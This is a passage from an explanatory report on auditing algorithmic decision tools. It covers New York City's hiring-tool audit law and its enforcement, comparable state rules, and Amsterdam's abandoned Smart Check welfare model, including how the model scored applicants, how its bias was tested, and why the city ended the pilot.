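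Some of the audits were almost worthless. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results showed nothing about how the tool treats people. Reports based on real applicants often pooled data from several employers, which the rules allow but which can hide bias. If a tool favoured men at one company and women at another, the combined figures could look balanced.

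### The Comptroller's audit and the changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

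Better phone lines would solve only part of the problem. An applicant who never got a notice usually doesn't know that software screened her, so she has no reason to call.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They reported that the department hadn't followed its own procedures or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither count includes employers that published nothing, which may have committed the worst violations.

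The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and so benefits from strict enforcement, report that the department agreed to track complaints, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. The department refused to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. These refusals matter more than the promises because a department that waits for complaints will rarely examine an employer that has decided, without telling anyone, that the law does not apply to it.

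Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, with more money and staff, under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year. The law firm was writing about the department's work in general, not about hiring tools.

The duties had not changed by August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described them. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them.

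### What a fuller audit would contain

Suppose a company uses software to rank applicants for call-centre jobs. A fuller audit would start with the purpose of the ranking. The company may want people who solve callers' problems, while the developer trained the software to find people who resemble current staff. The auditor would also record the software's version, where its data came from and how many applicants did not give their race or sex.

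Next, the auditor would check whether high scorers do better work. The company can compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance, but it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers studying bail decisions faced the same problem. One solution is to interview a random sample of low scorers without telling the interviewers the scores. If the interviewers would have hired 30 of 100 low-scoring women but 10 of 100 low-scoring men, the tool is overlooking more good women than good men, whatever its impact ratio. Interviewers have biases too, so this test is imperfect, but it is much better than having no information about the people the tool rejected.

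The auditor should also test the recruiters, as the Dane County trial tested judges. Some recruiters could read a set of applications with the ranking while others read the same applications without it. The auditor could also plant a few bad rankings to see which recruiters notice them.

For real decisions, the company would need to log each score, the cut-off and every override. An employer claiming the exemption would have to maintain that the score counted for less than the interview, and the logs would help in checking whether it did.

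Gerchick and colleagues want each report to explain who reviewed the results and how the company decides what to change, so the next year's auditor could begin by checking whether the company made those changes. They also want employers to register audits with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep all the audits on one public website, which would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching.

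All this would cost far more than dividing one percentage by another. A small employer could hardly afford it, but the vendor could do most of the work on validity once for all its customers, leaving each employer to examine its own cut-offs and recruiters. There is also less agreement on how to conduct such audits than the word "audit" suggests. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it.

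### Who pays the auditor

Even a well-designed audit depends on who conducts it.

| Audit | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The employer or developer | Potentially the code, data, logs and staff | The same organisation, which can fix the tool or bury the result |
| Commissioned | The employer or vendor | Whatever the client and vendor provide | Mainly the client |
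| Adversarial | A newspaper, university or campaign group | Public records and the tool's responses to test applications | Regulators, courts and the public, if the findings persuade them |

Local Law 144 requires an audit of the hiring tool, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The city doesn't approve auditors. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But an auditor that reports bad results may still lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

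An experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared plants that chose and paid their own auditors with plants whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The second group of auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their plants polluted less. New York could adopt a similar system by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Bias in hiring is harder to measure than pollution, though, so spot checks might work less well.

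Adversarial auditors don't depend on the company's goodwill. ProPublica used public records to examine COMPAS, and in a 2004 American experiment, economists answered job adverts with invented CVs and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. But outsiders usually can't see the logs or find out why a tool behaves as it does. An internal team can often do both and fix the problem within days, but it can also keep quiet. A regulator that can demand data is in the best position, provided it uses that power, because it has access and can also impose consequences.

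### Rules in other states

Other states have mostly chosen not to require audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Cunningham and Witt explain that employers there must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June the state postponed the detailed rules on these notices. An employer can't satisfy the Illinois law merely by publishing a bad audit result, as it can New York City's.

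California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. Bias testing can help an employer defend itself. The state's separate privacy rules, due to apply to existing tools from January 2027, set a stricter test of human involvement than New York's. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

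Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, went further than New York City's law by requiring many employers to assess a tool's impact every year, give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and let them correct their data and appeal. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before these duties took effect.

Connecticut's new law applies from October 2027 and covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, even if another factor counts for just as much. It requires no audit, but courts may consider bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. An earlier version of the bill would have made employers state their core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that duty. A rejected applicant will therefore learn the software's trade name and what data it analysed, but not why she didn't get the job.

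## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model built to be fair and explainable

Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to select welfare applications for officials to investigate. The city tested it far more thoroughly than New York's law requires employers to test their hiring software. That law also lets employers ignore a bad result, but Amsterdam abandoned its project in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. The people involved still disagree about whether the city built the wrong model or should never have built one.

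The city also gave its models and documents to journalists for a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

### Fewer investigations, better chosen

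Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may have to wait for their money in the meantime. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, supplied for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

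In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and screen applicants with less bias than its caseworkers did. In one internal document, it projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The city had reason to be careful after the childcare benefits scandal and its own use of an earlier "Fraud Scorecard", which rated applicants partly on their education, neighbourhood, gender and whether they had children.

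### Adding up 15 inputs

Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the existing process flagged only about 7% of people. The labels were also partly subjective, as the city admitted, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their expertise.

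The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. It learns a separate curve for each input, and the curve gives the number of points that each value of the input adds or subtracts. All the curves start flat. The training software adjusts the first one slightly to reduce the model's errors, adjusts the second to reduce the errors that remain, and goes round all the inputs many times. To score an applicant, the model reads one number from each curve, adds them to a fixed starting value b, and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

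s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose b is 0. An applicant's assets add 0.5, her three registered addresses add 0.3, an earlier benefit subtracts 0.4, and her other inputs cancel out. The sum is 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.60. Smart Check flagged everyone above 0.56, so it would flag her. If she had only one address, and that subtracted 0.1, the sum would be 0 and the risk 0.50, and she would escape investigation. (Models of this type can also have curves for pairs of inputs.)

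This explanation is faithful because the model calculates its score by adding up the values from the curves. Officials could see what had led to a flag, which the Dutch tax officials could not. But the curves don't show why having three addresses should count against anyone.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, the 15 inputs covered assets, income, earlier benefits, addresses and housing. The city left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. Leaving these out doesn't guarantee equal treatment. For example, if migrants move house more often than other people, the curve for addresses will raise their scores. The curve alone wouldn't reveal this, so the city still had to compare the results for different groups.

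### Choosing a measure of fairness

The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that was not worth investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
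| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

As with COMPAS, which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. A flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants, but the model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

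The city had a humane reason for choosing its measure, but the measure understates the problem. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were not worth investigating, they were 1.7 times as likely, and an applicant who has done nothing wrong would care more about this second ratio. The ratios differ because the city's measure also counts people whose applications were worth investigating, whom the model could not wrongly flag. About 60% of non-Dutch applications were labelled as worth investigating in the data, compared with 47% of Dutch ones.

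### The reviewers who approved and the council that refused

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Staff also completed several impact assessments, including one on privacy and one on human rights.

In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project, which staff had presented to it in late 2021. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform that describes the city's projects, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, as an early version of the model did. It also thought that processing so many people's data to catch a few irregularities was disproportionate, and it worried about the lack of democratic control. In its letter, the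 council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. Its developers could change the inputs people objected to, but no such change would answer an objection to the whole project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start.

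Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

### The first bias and the reweighting

In May 2022 staff ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

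The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few deployers do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model's bias against migrants, staff reweighted the training data, which means that they changed how much each past case counted. Suppose the data contain 500 people with a Western nationality, 250 of them worth investigating, and 500 with a non-Western nationality, 350 of them worth investigating. Overall, 60% were worth investigating. A common method chooses weights that make the figure 60% in both groups:

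| | Actual cases | Target | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

The model then gains less from inputs that mainly distinguish one group from the other. Amsterdam moved its weights in these same directions.

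Whether this improves a model depends on why the groups differed. If past investigators had been too hard on people with non-Western nationalities, the new weights help undo that, but if one group really made more mistakes in its applications, the model learns something false from the weights. The city couldn't easily tell which was true, because its evidence came from the investigators.

On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men, which staff hadn't tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely to get a wrong flag, and reweighting widened that gap.

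Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city and former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, warned officials about this sort of side effect. A model that treats migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision contains fewer people, which makes such biases harder to detect.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. If it flagged one, an enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating. A second officer then investigated it, and an official from another department made the final decision. The city trained its staff and gave them written instructions to guard against automation bias.

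The bias came back in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and some of it may be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% interval for that 2.2-point gap would run from 0.9 points higher for men to 5.3 points higher for women. The city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size.

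The investigators may also have contributed to the apparent bias of both the model and the caseworkers against Dutch people, because they decided which flags were wrong. If they were stricter with foreign applicants, they would have found fault with more of those applications, and the model's flags against foreigners would have looked justified. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the test could not have ruled it out.

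Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the city investigated more people than before, while the chance that an investigation was warranted hardly changed. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method in the city's final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare their decisions on the same applications. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If so, the city should have been able to make that comparison.

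Investigations probably increased because cases that deserve investigation were more common in the training data than among real applications. If they made up half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real risk of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but doesn't consider the bias easy to fix.

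### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He had required the project to prevent unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

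No test can show for certain whether a model discriminates, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. A better reason to stop was that the pilot had not clearly shown any benefit. Without a clear benefit, it is hard to justify even a moderate risk that some groups will face more needless investigations.

### What failed

Amsterdam's process arguably worked, since the city tested a model, got bad results and dropped it before it became routine. The tax authority, by contrast, used its model for six years without checking whom it selected. De Koning valued the city's willingness to find out whether its model worked. But the pilot could still do harm, because the people it flagged faced real investigations. The decision to stop also depended on an alderman overruling the team, which wanted an extra year, and a different alderman might have agreed to it.

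Critics think the city went wrong much earlier. Van der Vliet wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust that benefit recipients felt. De Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. In *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) reports that, according to the city's documents, 95% of applications are unclear or incomplete. Bagchi suggests that the city might not need an algorithm if it solved that problem.

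This is a strong argument, because a clearer form is cheap and doesn't put anyone under suspicion. But investigations would continue, because Dutch law requires cities to check applications and punish people who break the rules. Caseworkers were also already deciding whom to suspect. Van der Vliet accepts this, and says her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, also sees a double standard, since nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

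Berkers and Chen are right about the double standard, but a better model wouldn't necessarily be fairer, and the city would need different data to find out. In a 2024 letter prepared for the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink planned to add random checks to the usual ones to see whether bias affects whom officials investigate. Random checks would have been useful in 2019. They would have shown how common mistakes were in each group, given the developers more realistic training data, and measured the caseworkers' performance before anyone tried to improve on it.

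Bodaar, who helped lead the work, told the journalists that he no longer wants to use any AI to assess welfare applications.

### A stopping rule set in advance

Openresearch.amsterdam lists the pilot's goals, such as fewer false positives and less bias, but no figures that would have counted as success or failure. Afterwards, the team could see a reason to keep improving the model in the same results that gave the alderman a reason to end it. The city could have avoided some of this by writing down a rule before the pilot started, for example:

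- The model must find errors in a share of investigations at least five points higher than caseworkers do on the same applications.
- The gap in wrong flags between any two of the listed groups must not be larger than it is for caseworkers.
- The pilot must include enough applications to detect gaps of a stated size.
- If the results are inconclusive at the end, the city stops.

The last condition matters most, because inconclusive results are likely and a team that has worked on a model for years will usually want more time. The comparison with caseworkers is also useful because the city can measure it, whereas a demand for certainty would be impossible to meet. This comparison should not be the only test, since a model could be slightly fairer than very unfair caseworkers and still be unacceptable.

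### Impact assessments and registers in 2026

An impact assessment describes a system's purpose, legal basis and risks, and how the organisation will address those risks. It is most useful before the city builds the system, when a clearer application form is still an option. Smart Check went through many assessments, but they did not settle whether profiling applicants was justified. IJmker regards that as a political and ethical question that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

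Bagchi also doubts that the project had a proper legal basis. The project's privacy assessment relied on the city's general duty to examine whether people are entitled to welfare. Although the assessment acknowledged that the law describes this duty only in outline, the city went ahead with the project.

Many Dutch systems get less scrutiny than Smart Check did. European privacy law already requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their assessments of fraud detection and risk profiling algorithms, but could use documents from only four, covering 11 algorithms. Tilburg used such algorithms but had no assessments. The assessments that did exist often did not make clear what the data protection officer had advised. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met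 algoritmes'* (December 2025), from that city's audit office, concluded that staff don't always follow Utrecht's rules for using algorithms responsibly. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027.

Public registers are incomplete too. The Dutch national register contained 1,074 algorithms in September 2025, 662 of them from municipalities, but registration was voluntary. Amsterdam had 66 entries and Breda had none, although journalists had reported that Breda used data to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis. According to a government letter in the Tweede Kamer papers for 2025–2026, public bodies may sometimes withhold all or part of an entry on a risk-selection algorithm because fraudsters could use it to avoid detection, but they must be able to justify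 doing so. Bagchi finds the secrecy argument unconvincing and wants registration and the publication of assessments to be compulsory.

The city last changed its published entry on Smart Check in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry marks the system as out of use but leaves out the pilot's results. It still describes Smart Check as better than staff at choosing applications and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Someone from another city who consulted the entry might conclude that Smart Check had worked.

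There is little evidence that registers or impact assessments change decisions. Amsterdam removed inputs on the Participation Council's advice, reweighted the data because of the first bias test, and stopped because of doubts about bias after the pilot. Decisions of similar importance that came from the register are hard to find. Registers may still help journalists and researchers find systems worth investigating, but in this case Lighthouse Reports requested the documents in January 2023, before the city submitted its register entry.

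After an outside audit, the city's executive promised its audit office that it would approve high-risk algorithms itself and discuss with the city council how to exclude bias as far as possible (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It made these promises about seven weeks before Groot Wassink ended the pilot, but its reply doesn't mention Smart Check, so it is unclear whether the audit influenced him.

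### A say on whether to build

The city consulted the Participation Council two years after it had started designing Smart Check, when the question was mostly how to build the model. The Participation Council advised the city to stop 20 months before it did. One of the council's main concerns was discrimination, which was also the alderman's reason for stopping. Accepting that advice would have saved the city much of the money it spent on the project and spared some applicants an investigation. But the city would have learned less about its caseworkers' bias, which it measured only because it was building a model.

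Better safeguards might not have won the group over. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right to appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems, but people who oppose any use of AI in these decisions gain little from helping to choose its inputs.

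Benefit recipients can have real influence without a veto. Taxpayers and future applicants also have an interest in how the city checks applications, and elected councillors are supposed to weigh those interests. The city could ask the people affected for advice before it hires any developers, publish that advice with a written reply, and then have the city council vote on whether to build the system. Amsterdam would first need to decide whom to ask, because it discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.
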